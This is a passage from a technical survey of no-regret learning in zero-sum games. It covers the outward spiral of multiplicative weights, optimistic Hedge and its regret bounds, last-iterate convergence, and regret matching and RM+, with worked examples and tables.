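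The geometry of payoff space explains why the drift is outward. As a function of u and v, the divergence D in the example has slopes p − 0.4 and q − 0.4, and one step moves (u, v) by 5η(q − 0.4) and −5η(p − 0.4). The step is at right angles to the gradient, so it runs along the tangent of the loop. D is convex in these coordinates, and a straight step along the tangent of a convex loop ends outside it. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) uses this picture to show how an optimistic correction to the step turns the drift inward. A regularising reward for staying mixed can also pull play inwards.

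The table shows the example for two learning rates, with each run starting from an even split. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of row 1 and column 1.

| Round | Play at η = 0.5 | D | Play at η = 0.1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.169 | 0.54, 0.42 | 0.043 |
| 11 | 0.17, 0.76 | 0.440 | 0.54, 0.34 | 0.047 |
| 16 | 0.95, 0.26 | 1.24 | 0.48, 0.28 | 0.050 |
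| 21 | 0.26, 0.003 | 1.76 | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.053 |

Close to the equilibrium, D grows by a factor of 1 + 1.44η² per round. At η = 0.5, a lap takes about 12 rounds and multiplies D by about 36. At η = 0.1, it takes about 53 rounds and doubles D. The number of rounds per lap scales as 1/η and the growth per round as η², so reducing η slows the spiral, but no positive η stops it.

D also grows without bound. Suppose it stayed below some bound forever. Play would then remain in a region that excludes both the boundary, where D is infinite, and a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which it has already left. In that region the rise per round has a positive minimum, so D would pass the bound after finitely many rounds. This argument is from Cheung's *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, which proved the outward drift independently in the same year.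 D's growth means that, for any threshold, there is a round after which at least one probability is always below it.

The probability that approaches zero need not always be the same one. Cheung proves that if the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed and η is small enough, at least two probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often and also rise back above a fixed level infinitely often. The corresponding actions therefore return after being nearly abandoned, but slowly.

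### What the spiral costs the average

The same logarithms give an exact formula for the error of the average strategies. Summing the update over T rounds expresses each player's regret through the growth of its probabilities and its Z factors, and the Z factors add up to the rise in D. For a game with a fully mixed equilibrium this gives

Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (L + D_end − D_start) / (ηT),

where L is the largest rise in the logarithm of any of the row player's probabilities plus the same quantity for the column player. From a uniform start with n actions each, L is at most 2 ln n. After 20 rounds of the example at η = 0.5, L is 1.08 and D has risen by 1.72, so the gap of the average is 2.80/10 = 0.28. The pair that the players would use next, in round 21, has a gap of 1.21.

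With a fixed η, the average reaches an exact equilibrium only if D grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The general bound allows D to rise by η²ρ²/4 every round, where ρ is the range of the payoffs, so the guaranteed error has a floor of order η. Actual growth may be slower, because a player who almost always picks one action has payoffs with little variance. Cheung left open whether D grows linearly. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) answers the question for gradient descent, a close relative of multiplicative weights, in games where each player has two actions. Total regret grows like √T for every fixed step size, so the averages converge to the exact equilibrium.

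The outward spiral is slight when η is tuned to the horizon. The tuned rate makes η²T equal to 8(ln n)/ρ², so D rises by at most 2 ln n over the run. In the example, 125,000 rounds guarantee a gap of 0.01. Over those rounds, play circles the equilibrium about fifty times and D grows from 0.04 to roughly 0.10. The last iterate is still useless as an answer, mainly because play orbits the equilibrium, as the differential equation predicts, rather than because it spirals outward.

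### Games without a fully mixed equilibrium

Many games have actions that no equilibrium uses. Add a third row to the example that pays 0 against both columns. Against (0.4, 0.6) it earns 0 while the other rows earn 0.2, so the equilibrium stays the same and gives row 3 probability zero. The formula for dD/dt still holds, but x·Ay\* is now 0.2(1 − x(3)), and so

dD/dt = −0.2 · x(3).

The divergence falls as long as the player uses row 3. Over time row 3 earns 0.2 less than the average, so its probability shrinks roughly like exp(−0.2t), leaving the old orbit on rows 1 and 2. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove in general that the probabilities of actions that no equilibrium uses go to zero, and play then keeps moving among the other actions without settling. The only exception is a game whose single equilibrium is pure, where one action per player survives and the last iterate converges. *From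 Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) proves the matching result for a single population playing against itself, where recurrence occurs if and only if a fully mixed equilibrium exists.

In discrete time, row 3 lowers D by 0.2ηx(3) per round, while the finite step raises it by an amount of order η². If η is small, D falls at first, then rises once x(3) is small. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) show that play approaches the smallest set of strategies that contains all equilibria and then moves away from the equilibria within it. They also show that this outward drift occurs when players have different or decreasing learning rates.

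### Chaos and noise

In payoff space, finite steps expand volume instead of preserving it. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, calculate that one round multiplies a small volume by about 1 + Cη², where C is the variance of the payoff entries after subtracting their row and column averages under current play. C is zero only in trivial games where both players have a dominant action. In the example, C is 25p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is 1.44 at equilibrium but only 0.012 at the point play reaches in round 21 at η = 0.5.

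A second argument, which does not use D, shows that exponential volume growth forces play towards the boundary. Each log-odds changes by at most a fixed multiple of η per round, so the volume of a blob can grow only polynomially with time. If the blob stayed in the interior, where C is bounded below, its volume would grow exponentially and eventually exceed this polynomial bound. Some point of every blob must therefore leave the interior.

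Expansion also separates nearby starting points. Cheung and Piliouras show that a small difference doubles in time at most of order 1/η² while play stays away from the boundary, and they call the rule chaotic for this reason. Two runs that differ only in rounding error can end up with quite different current strategies, although the guarantee for the average strategies holds for both. The result concerns cumulative payoffs, and Cheung and Piliouras caution in a follow-up paper that expansion in these payoffs need not mean that the strategies themselves are unstable near the boundary.

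That follow-up, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020), proves that arbitrarily close to any starting point, even one next to the equilibrium, there is another from which both players eventually put almost all their probability on a single action each. The theorem covers almost all zero-sum games but requires a very small learning rate. For the running example and a threshold of 99%, it requires η below about 10⁻²². The simulation at η = 0.5 came near such a state within 18 rounds, with row 1 at 0.87 and column 2 at 0.98, so the behaviour is not confined to the rates that the proof covers.

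Random sampling, which large solvers use to save computation, does not keep play near the equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that when players respond to sampled actions instead of full mixed strategies, play still converges to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player game, though the learning rate must be small enough if the equilibrium is not fully mixed. Noise also breaks the closed orbits of continuous time. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) adds random disturbances to the differential equation and finds that the conserved quantity then grows without bound on average.

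## Optimistic multiplicative weights: faster averages and slow last iterates

Plain multiplicative weights spirals outwards because every step follows payoffs that are already one round old. Optimistic multiplicative weights, also called optimistic Hedge, changes the exponent. It uses twice the latest payoff vector minus the one before:

xₜ₊₁(i) = xₜ(i) · exp(η[2gₜ(i) − gₜ₋₁(i)]) / Zₜ, with g₀ = 0.

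If the initial strategy is uniform, summing the exponents gives xₜ₊₁(i) proportional to exp(η[Gₜ(i) + gₜ(i)]), so the player acts as if the latest payoffs were about to repeat. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) derived this rule in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* and described it as ordinary exponential weights with a factor of 2 on the latest loss vector.

In the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], suppose both players start from an even split with η = 0.25. In round 1, row 1 earns 0.5 more than row 2. In round 2, the row player plays (0.562, 0.438), the column player plays (0.438, 0.562), and row 1's advantage falls to 0.189. The plain rule would raise row 1's weight again. The optimistic rule uses 2 × 0.189 − 0.5 = −0.122 and lowers it. Row 1's true advantage in round 3 is −0.148, so the correction lowered row 1's weight one round early and by about the right amount.

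### How the correction damps the spiral

Close to the equilibrium of this game, the recursion has an exact solution. With θ = 1.2η, the plain rule multiplies the divergence D from equilibrium by 1 + θ² every round. For θ up to 1/2, the optimistic rule multiplies it by (1 + √(1 − 4θ²))/2. For small θ this is about 1 − θ², so the correction turns a slow outward drift into an inward drift of about the same size.

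| η | Factor on D per round, plain | Factor on D per round, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.014 | 0.985 |
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

At η = 0.5 the optimistic rule also spirals outwards, because the correction overshoots. In this game, that happens once η exceeds about 0.48. With optimism, η does not have to shrink as the run gets longer, but it still has to be small relative to the payoffs.

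### Regret bounded by variation in payoffs

The guarantee for the average comes from a sharper regret bound. Let hₜ be the strategy that plain multiplicative weights would play after t rounds. The optimistic player reaches xₜ by updating hₜ₋₁ with the guess gₜ₋₁. When the true payoffs gₜ arrive, updating hₜ₋₁ with them gives hₜ. Measure payoff vectors by their largest absolute entry and strategies by the sum of absolute entries. For a player with n actions, Rakhlin and Sridharan's lemma then gives

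R ≤ (ln n)/η + Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖·‖hₜ − xₜ‖ − (1/2η) Σₜ (‖hₜ − xₜ‖² + ‖xₜ − hₜ₋₁‖²).

The first sum is the cost of wrong guesses. The second is a credit for movement, which the proof for plain multiplicative weights threw away. Since ab ≤ ηa² + b²/(4η), half of the credit for ‖hₜ − xₜ‖² absorbs that factor in the cost. What remains of the credit is at least a constant times ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖², by the triangle inequality. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* calls the result "regret bounded by variation in utilities", or RVU, and proves it with these constants:

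R ≤ (ln n)/η + η Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − (1/4η) Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖².

The corresponding bound for plain multiplicative weights has the payoffs themselves in the middle sum instead of their changes, so that sum grows with T even against an opponent who never changes strategy.

Now let both players use the rule in an m-by-n game with payoffs between −1 and 1. If the column player moves from yₜ₋₁ to yₜ, no row's payoff changes by more than ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖, and the same holds with the players swapped. One player's movement is thus the other's prediction error. Adding the two bounds gives

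R₁ + R₂ ≤ (ln m + ln n)/η + 2η + (η − 1/(4η)) · Σₜ (‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖² + ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖²),

where the 2η pays for round 1, in which the guess is zero. At η = 1/2 the last coefficient vanishes and the total regret is at most 2(ln m + ln n) + 1, however long the run. Dividing by T gives the gap of the average strategies, which therefore falls like 1/T.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, as in the earlier table of rounds for plain multiplicative weights, the regret bound halves and the best rate is η = 1. The number of rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.01 falls by a factor of nearly a hundred:

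| Actions per player | Plain | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46,000 | 511 |
| 1,000 | 138,000 | 1,432 |
| 1,000,000 | 276,000 | 2,814 |

For a gap of 0.001, the ratio is nearly 1,000. In general, the safe rate is one over the payoff range, which is 1/3 in the running example. There, about 420 rounds are enough instead of 125,000.

Each player's regret is bounded too. The two regrets cannot sum to less than zero, so if η is a little below 1/2, the inequality limits the total movement of both players over the whole run, which limits the variation term in each player's bound. Chen and Peng showed that two players using the plain rule have no such guarantee.

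The players can use different rules, as long as each satisfies an RVU bound with suitable constants. The guess can also be an average over the last few rounds, but this makes the variation term larger. Regret matching has a predictive version too, though it is less stable. Against an opponent who does something else, a fixed η = 1/2 can lead to high regret. Rakhlin and Sridharan therefore set η from the observed variation and mix in a tiny amount of the uniform strategy, which keeps regret within a logarithmic factor of √T in the worst case.

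### Can any rule do better than 1/T?

In 2011, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues built an algorithm that converged at a rate within logarithmic factors of 1/T when both players used it, but it needed careful interleaving of rounds. They asked whether a simple rule, such as a modified multiplicative weights, could match that rate, and Rakhlin and Sridharan later answered the question. The 2011 work also proved that no pair of rules can beat order 1/T if each player sees only its own payoffs. That lower bound did not depend on the number of actions, so the factor ln m + ln n might have been an artefact of the optimistic rule or of its proof.

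Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge*, proved that the two players' regrets can reach (ln m)/η and (ln n)/η′ for learning rates η and η′, up to a term that vanishes as T grows. To see why such regret is unavoidable, consider a game in which one row earns slightly more than all the others whatever the column player does. The row player has to raise that row's probability from 1/m towards 1. The smaller the advantage, the longer this takes, and the total loss comes to about (ln m)/η. At η = η′ = 1/2, the lower bound on total regret matches the logarithmic terms of the upper bound 2(ln m + ln n) + 1, including their constant, so a better proof could not reduce those terms.

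Tsuchiya also found that the bound on total regret can be improved somewhat when the players have very different numbers of actions and each knows how many the other has. With a million rows and ten columns, using η ≈ 1.17 for the row player and η′ ≈ 0.21 for the column player lowers the bound from 33.2 to 23.9. For m rows and n columns, the improved bound is of order √(ln m · ln n).

That left open whether some other rule could avoid the logarithm. Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, showed that no pair of deterministic rules can. For any such pair, there is a game on which the gap of the averages after T rounds is at least about log₂(min{m, n})/(24T), once T exceeds that logarithm. This holds even if each player sees everything the other does. Optimistic multiplicative weights is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when both players have the same number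 of actions.

The proof builds the bad game while the rules are running. After the players choose xₜ and yₜ, it adds to the payoff matrix the piece

(1/3)(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)vₜᵀ,

where u₀ is the all-ones vector, uₜ is orthogonal to every strategy the row player has used so far, and vₜ is orthogonal to every strategy of the column player. These pieces leave all earlier feedback unchanged, so deterministic rules would have made the same choices on the finished matrix. The construction keeps one entry of uₜ, for a row i, and one entry of vₜ, for a column j, equal to 1 throughout. Row i then earns exactly zero against everything. Against column j the pieces telescope, and every strategy that the row player used earns −1/3. The best fixed choices in hindsight therefore beat actual play by 1/3 per round in total, and the sum of the regrets grows by that amount.

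The construction lasts for only about log₂ min{m, n} rounds, because orthogonality to a new strategy forces about half of the entries that still equal 1 to change. This halving produces the logarithm in the bound.

When m is larger than n, but not exponentially larger, a variant of the construction gives a lower bound of √(ln m · ln n), matching the 2025 upper bound. Some such condition is necessary, because Tsuchiya describes rules whose regrets never exceed 4 in games with two columns, however many rows there are. The theorems do not cover rules that randomise internally.

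They also concern only the plain average. On a fixed game, the current strategies could converge much faster.

### Convergence of the last iterate

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges to the equilibrium if the equilibrium is unique and η is small enough. Uniqueness is a mild assumption, since a matrix with randomly drawn entries has a unique equilibrium with probability one. In the proof, D falls by at least order η³ every round until play is near the equilibrium, where the update is a contraction. The theorem gives no rate, and the required η depends on the game in a way the proof does not specify.

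*Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2020) removed the second limitation. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, any learning rate up to 1/8 works for every game with a unique equilibrium, and D falls at a linear rate, meaning by at least a constant factor per round. The proof starts from the same movement credits that produce the 1/T average, but uses the equilibrium as the fixed comparison strategy. If each player switched to their equilibrium strategy against the other's current play, their combined gain would never be negative. After the first round, the divergence from equilibrium to the corrected strategies hₜ, plus one sixteenth of the divergence between hₜ and xₜ, can therefore only fall.

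The constant in this rate depends on the game and can be extremely close to 1. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that this is a real defect of the rule. They used a 2-by-2 game with a small parameter δ. In payoffs to the row player, it is equivalent to this one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 − δ | 1/2 |
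| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

At equilibrium the row player chooses row 1 with probability 1/(1 + δ), which is almost 1, and the column player chooses column 1 with probability just under 1/2. Starting from an even split, play goes through three stages.

1. Column 1 is at first much worse for the column player, who moves towards column 2. Row 1 then pays better, and its probability rises past 1/(1 + δ).
2. Column 1 is now the better column, but by at most δ per round. The column player needs on the order of 1/δ rounds to undo its early preference for column 2. Throughout this time row 1 keeps out-earning row 2 by a substantial amount, so its lead in total payoff grows to order 1/δ.
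3. The column player reaches the equilibrium mixture. The row player should now start using row 2, but exponential weights depend on totals, and row 1's lead takes another 1/δ rounds or so to disappear. The column player meanwhile keeps adding weight to column 1, until the gap is a constant that does not shrink with δ.

Play then swings back and repeats the cycle in slowly shrinking loops. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the probability of row 1 came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, and Cai and colleagues needed a thousand digits of precision to track it.

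The last iterate converges on each of these games. But for any number of rounds, there is a δ for which the gap is still large after that many rounds, so no convergence rate that depends only on T and the size of the matrix can hold for all games.

Optimistic gradient descent avoids this problem. Once row 1 has probability 1, the projection back onto the set of valid strategies discards any further advantage that row 1 gains, so the player starts using row 2 almost as soon as it becomes better. Cai and colleagues call such rules forgetful. On every game, the gap of its last iterate falls like 1/√T times a polynomial in the number of actions.

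Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with a squared Euclidean regulariser gets stuck in the same way, so the exponential form is not the cause. This algorithm is a close relative of optimistic gradient descent, but it stores total payoffs. Regret matching and RM+ differ in a similar way, since RM+ resets negative totals to zero. Cai and colleagues proved their result for fixed learning rates and conjecture that decreasing ones don't help. In their experiments, an adaptive rate made the loops smaller but each loop took longer.

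The optimistic exponential rule has also done poorly on this measure in practice. Wei and colleagues found that optimistic gradient descent generally converged faster in their experiments, although both rules have linear rates. In *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) studied a variant of multiplicative weights that matches and sometimes beats optimistic gradient descent. In each round, the players compute a near-best response to each other's current strategy, then take a small multiplicative step against that response.

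This helps on the slow game above because, as soon as the probability of row 1 exceeds its equilibrium value, the column player's best response is column 1, against which row 2 earns more. The row player therefore shifts probability back to row 2 before row 1 can build up a lead. However, the variant no longer has small regret against arbitrary opponents.

A solver can also avoid relying on the current strategies. For example, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a new algorithm whose last iterate is the fast-converging average.

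### The best iterate and the typical iterate

Even when the last iterate converges slowly, earlier iterates can be good strategies. In the slow game, play passes close to the pair (row 1, column 2) in the first stage. That pair has a gap of only δ, because the column player could gain δ by switching and the row player could gain nothing.

Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…*, used this to prove a best-iterate rate for all 2-by-2 games with a fully mixed equilibrium. If δ is the smallest equilibrium probability, some early iterate has a gap of order δ, and later the average gap of the pairs played is at most of order T^(−1/4)·δ^(−1/2). The first bound grows with δ and the second shrinks, so the worst case is where they are equal, at δ = T^(−1/6). The best iterate therefore has a gap of at most order T^(−1/6).

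A typical iterate is much worse than the best one. On the slow game, a block of about 1/δ rounds with a large gap begins after at most order (1/δ)·ln(1/δ) rounds. If that block ends at round T, the average gap over the first T rounds is therefore at least of order 1/ln T. Keeping the best pair of strategies so far gives a useful answer, but stopping at a random round may not.

### Why play slows down near the boundary

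Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the slow convergence by treating D as an energy that optimism reduces. The plain rule raises D by about η²V/2 per round, where V is the sum of the two players' payoff variances under their own strategies. The optimistic correction removes about η²V, but the finite step still adds η²V/2, so for small η, D falls by about η²V/2 per round.

They prove that the drop lies between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4 in games with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium. The proof requires a very small learning rate, below 0.0017 in the running example, although the calculation near that game's equilibrium allows rates up to 0.48.

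D almost stops falling when V is close to zero. For a player with two actions, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two payoffs, which vanishes as p nears 0 or 1. In payoff space, the energy function is almost flat near this boundary. In the slow game with δ = 0.01, when row 1 has probability close to 1, the row player contributes almost nothing to V, and the column player contributes at most δ²/4 because its two payoffs differ by at most δ. With η = 0.1, D then falls by roughly 10⁻⁷ per round at most, from a starting value of 0.64. Play spends most of each loop in this region, with row 1's probability close to 1.

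Lazarsfeld and colleagues illustrate the effect with two versions of a 2-by-2 game, each run for 1,500 rounds at η = 0.2. When both players' equilibrium strategy is (0.5, 0.5), play soon spirals in to the equilibrium. When it is (0.9, 0.1), play converges much more slowly. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the first equilibrium and 0.09 at the second, and play around the second repeatedly passes closer to the boundary, where the factor is smaller still.

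From a uniform start on a 2-by-2 game, their bound on the number of rounds needed to cut D by a fixed factor grows like 16^(1/δ), where δ is again the smallest equilibrium probability. That is 256 for δ = 0.5 and about 10¹² for δ = 0.1, before other constants. They also construct games on which the number of rounds grows exponentially in 1/δ, so a better proof could not remove the exponential dependence. The worst case is an equilibrium in which both players' strategies are nearly pure.

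Convergence can also be slow when some large changes in strategy barely alter the payoffs, because the players then get little signal to act on. This cause is independent of the boundary and can arise even when the equilibrium is uniform.

The rule's convergence rate also depends on how distance is measured. Total variation, the second measure in the table, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two strategies, added over the players.

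| | Divergence D | Total variation | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, rate may depend on the game | Linear | Linear | Linear |
| Last iterate, one rate for all games of a given size | None | None | None |
| Best iterate, one rate for all games of a given size | None | None | √(ln T / T), proved for 2-by-2 games |

The last entry improves on the T^(−1/6) of Cai and colleagues (2025). The other two entries in that row come from a negative result. For any T, there is a 2-by-2 game in which the first T pairs are all at least 1/3 from the equilibrium in total variation distance.

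A pair of strategies can have a small gap and still be far from equilibrium, because a player may lose very little by playing the wrong mixture. In the slow game, the pair (row 1, column 2) has a gap of δ, yet the column player's strategy is about 1/2 away from its equilibrium mixture in total variation. The best iterate is a good choice for someone who wants a strategy that is hard to exploit, since the gap measures exactly that, but it may not be close to the equilibrium probabilities.

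The linear rate does not require a unique equilibrium either. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends the energy argument to a class of multiplayer games that includes every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. It compares optimism with an idealised implicit step, in which each player responds to the payoffs of the round about to be played. The implicit step reduces the energy, and the optimistic step stays close enough to it to do the same. When there are many equilibria, play converges to one determined by the starting strategies.

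## Regret matching and regret matching+

Multiplicative weights needs a learning rate suited to the payoffs, with or without the optimistic correction. Regret matching (RM) has no learning rate. For every action i, the player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by always playing i:

rₜ(i) = rₜ₋₁(i) + dₜ(i), where dₜ(i) = gₜ(i) − xₜ·gₜ and r₀ = 0.

The next strategy plays each action in proportion to the positive part of its total:

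xₜ₊₁(i) = [rₜ(i)]⁺ / Σⱼ [rₜ(j)]⁺,

where [z]⁺ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The player's regret is the largest of the totals. If no total is positive, the rule allows any strategy, and most programs play uniformly.

The rule comes from *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), in which Hart and Mas-Colell sought a simple way for any number of players to reach a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal may coordinate the players, and nobody gains by disobeying it. Their main procedure keeps a separate regret for every pair of actions j and k, which is how much the player would have gained by playing k each time they chose j. The rule above, which keeps one total per action, appears in their discussion section as a "particularly simple procedure" and is the version game solvers use.

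### Two rounds by hand

In the game A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], suppose both players start by playing each action with probability 0.5. Row 1 yields 0.5 and row 2 yields 0, while the row player's mixed strategy yields 0.25, so the cumulative regrets are 0.25 for row 1 and −0.25 for row 2. Only row 1 has positive regret, so the row player switches to (1, 0). The column player's cumulative regrets are −0.25 and 0.25, so it switches to (0, 1).

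In round 2, the players choose row 1 and column 2. The row player loses 1 but would have won 1 with row 2, so the regret for row 2 rises by 2 and the total regrets become 0.25 and 1.75. The row player's next strategy is (0.125, 0.875). The table compares regret matching with multiplicative weights at η = 0.5. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of row 1 and column 1, and the table's last column shows RM+, a variant explained below.

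| Round | Multiplicative weights | RM | RM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.59, 0.34 | 0.13, 0 | 0.11, 0 |
| 4 | 0.55, 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.45, 0.18 | 0, 0.33 | 0.50, 1 |

The size of the first payoff difference has no effect on RM's first move. If row 1 had earned 0.0005 more than row 2 instead of 0.5 more, the row player would still have moved to (1, 0). Later moves shrink as the totals grow, because each new payoff then changes the proportions less.

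### Blackwell approachability

RM's guarantee goes back to a theorem David Blackwell published in 1956. He studied repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector, and asked when a player can make the average payoff approach a given convex set whatever the opponent does. He proved that this is possible exactly when, for every half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) that contains the set, the player has a mixed strategy that keeps the next expected payoff in that half-space against every opponent action.

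The proof also gives an algorithm. While the average vector lies outside the target, the player finds the nearest point of the target and takes the hyperplane through that point perpendicular to the line joining it to the average. The player then chooses a strategy that keeps the next vector on the target's side of the hyperplane, so each new vector pulls the average towards the target.

For regret, the vector in round t is dₜ, and the target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. The nearest target point to r replaces its positive entries by zero, so the line from that point to r is the vector [r]⁺. The half-space to force contains every vector z with [r]⁺·z ≤ 0. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the player can do this by playing in proportion to [r]⁺ itself, since for any strategy x

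x·d = x·g − x·g = 0.

The new regret vector therefore lies on the boundary, whatever the opponent did. In the example, the row player's totals after round 1 are (0.25, −0.25), so [r]⁺ = (0.25, 0). Playing row 1 makes the first entry of the next regret vector zero, and that vector is (0, 2).

This right angle gives the regret bound. Let ‖v‖ be the Euclidean length of a vector. Replacing the old totals by their positive parts can only increase the new positive totals, so

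‖[rₜ]⁺‖² ≤ ‖[rₜ₋₁]⁺ + dₜ‖² = ‖[rₜ₋₁]⁺‖² + 2[rₜ₋₁]⁺·dₜ + ‖dₜ‖².

The middle term is zero, as in Pythagoras' theorem. The squared length therefore grows by at most ‖dₜ‖² per round. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, each of the n entries of dₜ is at most 1 in size, so ‖dₜ‖² ≤ n. After T rounds,

R ≤ ‖[r_T]⁺‖ ≤ √(nT).

This proof holds against any opponent and for every T at once, so the player does not need to know the horizon.

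### The number of actions

For multiplicative weights the bound is √((T ln n)/2). The factor √n in RM's bound is much worse for large n. If both players have n actions, RM guarantees a gap of at most 2√(n/T), which leads to these numbers of rounds for a gap of 0.01:

| Actions per player | Multiplicative weights | RM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000 | 138,000 | 40 million |
| 1,000,000 | 276,000 | 40 billion |

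The proof's bound is loose because it replaces the largest total regret with the length of the whole regret vector. If n actions share the regret equally, the largest total is 1/√n of the length. So the table is a poor guide to practical performance. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) note in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* that RM+ has outperformed methods whose bounds grow more slowly with the number of actions.

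The matching game and the one-column game, used earlier to test the learning rate, give a fairer comparison. After 10,000 rounds the regrets are:

| | Matching game | One-column game |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights, η tuned to the horizon | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| RM | 50 | 0.5 |

In the one-column game, RM always plays row 1 from round 2 onwards, so its only regret comes from the even split in round 1. In the matching game, the two regret totals are equal after every second round. If both equal r, two more rounds raise them to r + 1/(4r), so the regret after T rounds is about √T/2. RM does worse than tuned multiplicative weights on the matching game and much better on the one-column game.

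### Polynomial and exponential potentials

RM and multiplicative weights belong to the same family of rules, which Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) describe in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*. Each rule starts from a potential, a function that measures how far the regret vector is from the target. The player plays each action in proportion to the slope of the potential in that action's direction. The right-angle argument works for any such rule because x·d = 0 means that the new regret vector d has no component along the potential's gradient. The potential can therefore grow only through curvature terms.

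RM uses the length ‖[r]⁺‖ as its potential, and the slope in direction i is proportional to [r(i)]⁺. Changing the exponent from 2 to p gives the polynomial potential

(Σᵢ ([r(i)]⁺)^p)^(1/p),

whose rule plays each action in proportion to the power p − 1 of its positive total. Multiplicative weights uses the exponential potential

(1/η) ln Σᵢ exp(η r(i)).

The function (1/η) ln Σⱼ exp(η r(j)) has slope exp(η r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(η r(j)) with respect to r(i). These slopes are the multiplicative weights probabilities, because the regret r(i) differs from the total payoff Gₜ(i) by the same amount for every action.

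Raising p brings the polynomial rule's dependence on n closer to that of multiplicative weights. The errata to *Prediction Learning and Games* correct the regret bound for payoffs between 0 and 1 to √(p·n^(2/p)·T). Taking p = 2 ln n gives √(2e·T ln n), which is about 3.3 times the bound for tuned multiplicative weights. With a thousand actions, the player would raise the regrets to a power of about 12.8, and the bound would be 6.1√T, compared with 31.6√T for regret matching. The rule still has no learning rate, and the player can run it without knowing T.

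The extreme exponents do not guarantee sublinear regret, because their potentials have corners where the strategy jumps. As p goes to infinity, the player puts all its probability on the action with the largest total payoff, which is fictitious play. In the matching game, an opponent who always picks the column that doesn't match the player's row then keeps the player from earning anything over T rounds, while the better row would have earned at least T/2.

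At p = 1, the player plays all actions with positive totals equally often. Suppose the opponent chooses column 1 when row 2 alone has a positive total, and column 2 otherwise. The changes in the two rows' totals are then:

| Rows with positive totals | Row player's strategy | Change in row 1's total | Change in row 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, or neither | (1/2, 1/2) | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Row 1 only | (1, 0) | 0 | +1 |
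| Row 2 only | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |

In every case, row 1's total plus three times row 2's total grows by at least 1 per round. After T rounds the larger total is at least T/4, so regret per round does not go to zero. Every finite exponent greater than 1 works.

Multiplicative weights depends only on what the actions would have earned, whereas RM compares each action with what the player actually earned and gives zero probability to every action that would have done worse. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that a rule in their class cannot ignore the player's own payoffs if its strategy depends only on the average regrets per round. Adding a constant to all regrets would not change the strategy of a rule that ignored them, and the only potentials with this property depend on the largest regret alone, which leads back to fictitious play. The result does not apply to multiplicative weights because its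 strategy also depends on the round number, through an exponent equal to η times the number of rounds times the average regret. RM gives the same strategy from average regrets as from total regrets, so it does not need the round number.

### Resetting negative totals

Regret matching+ (RM+), which Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, changes one step of the rule. After each round, the player resets every negative total to zero:

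qₜ(i) = [qₜ₋₁(i) + dₜ(i)]⁺.

RM+ then plays each action in proportion to q. Tammelin meant it as a practical fix to stop large negative regrets from building up. RM+ is the update rule in CFR+, the algorithm used to solve limit hold'em.

The worked example shows the effect. After round 2, the column player's total for column 1 is −3.25 under RM and 0 under RM+. In round 3 the row player mostly chooses row 2, and column 1 is the better reply to it. Column 1's total rises to 1.44 under RM+, and the column player chooses it 85% of the time in round 4. Under RM the total is still −1.88, so the column player does not choose column 1 until round 5.

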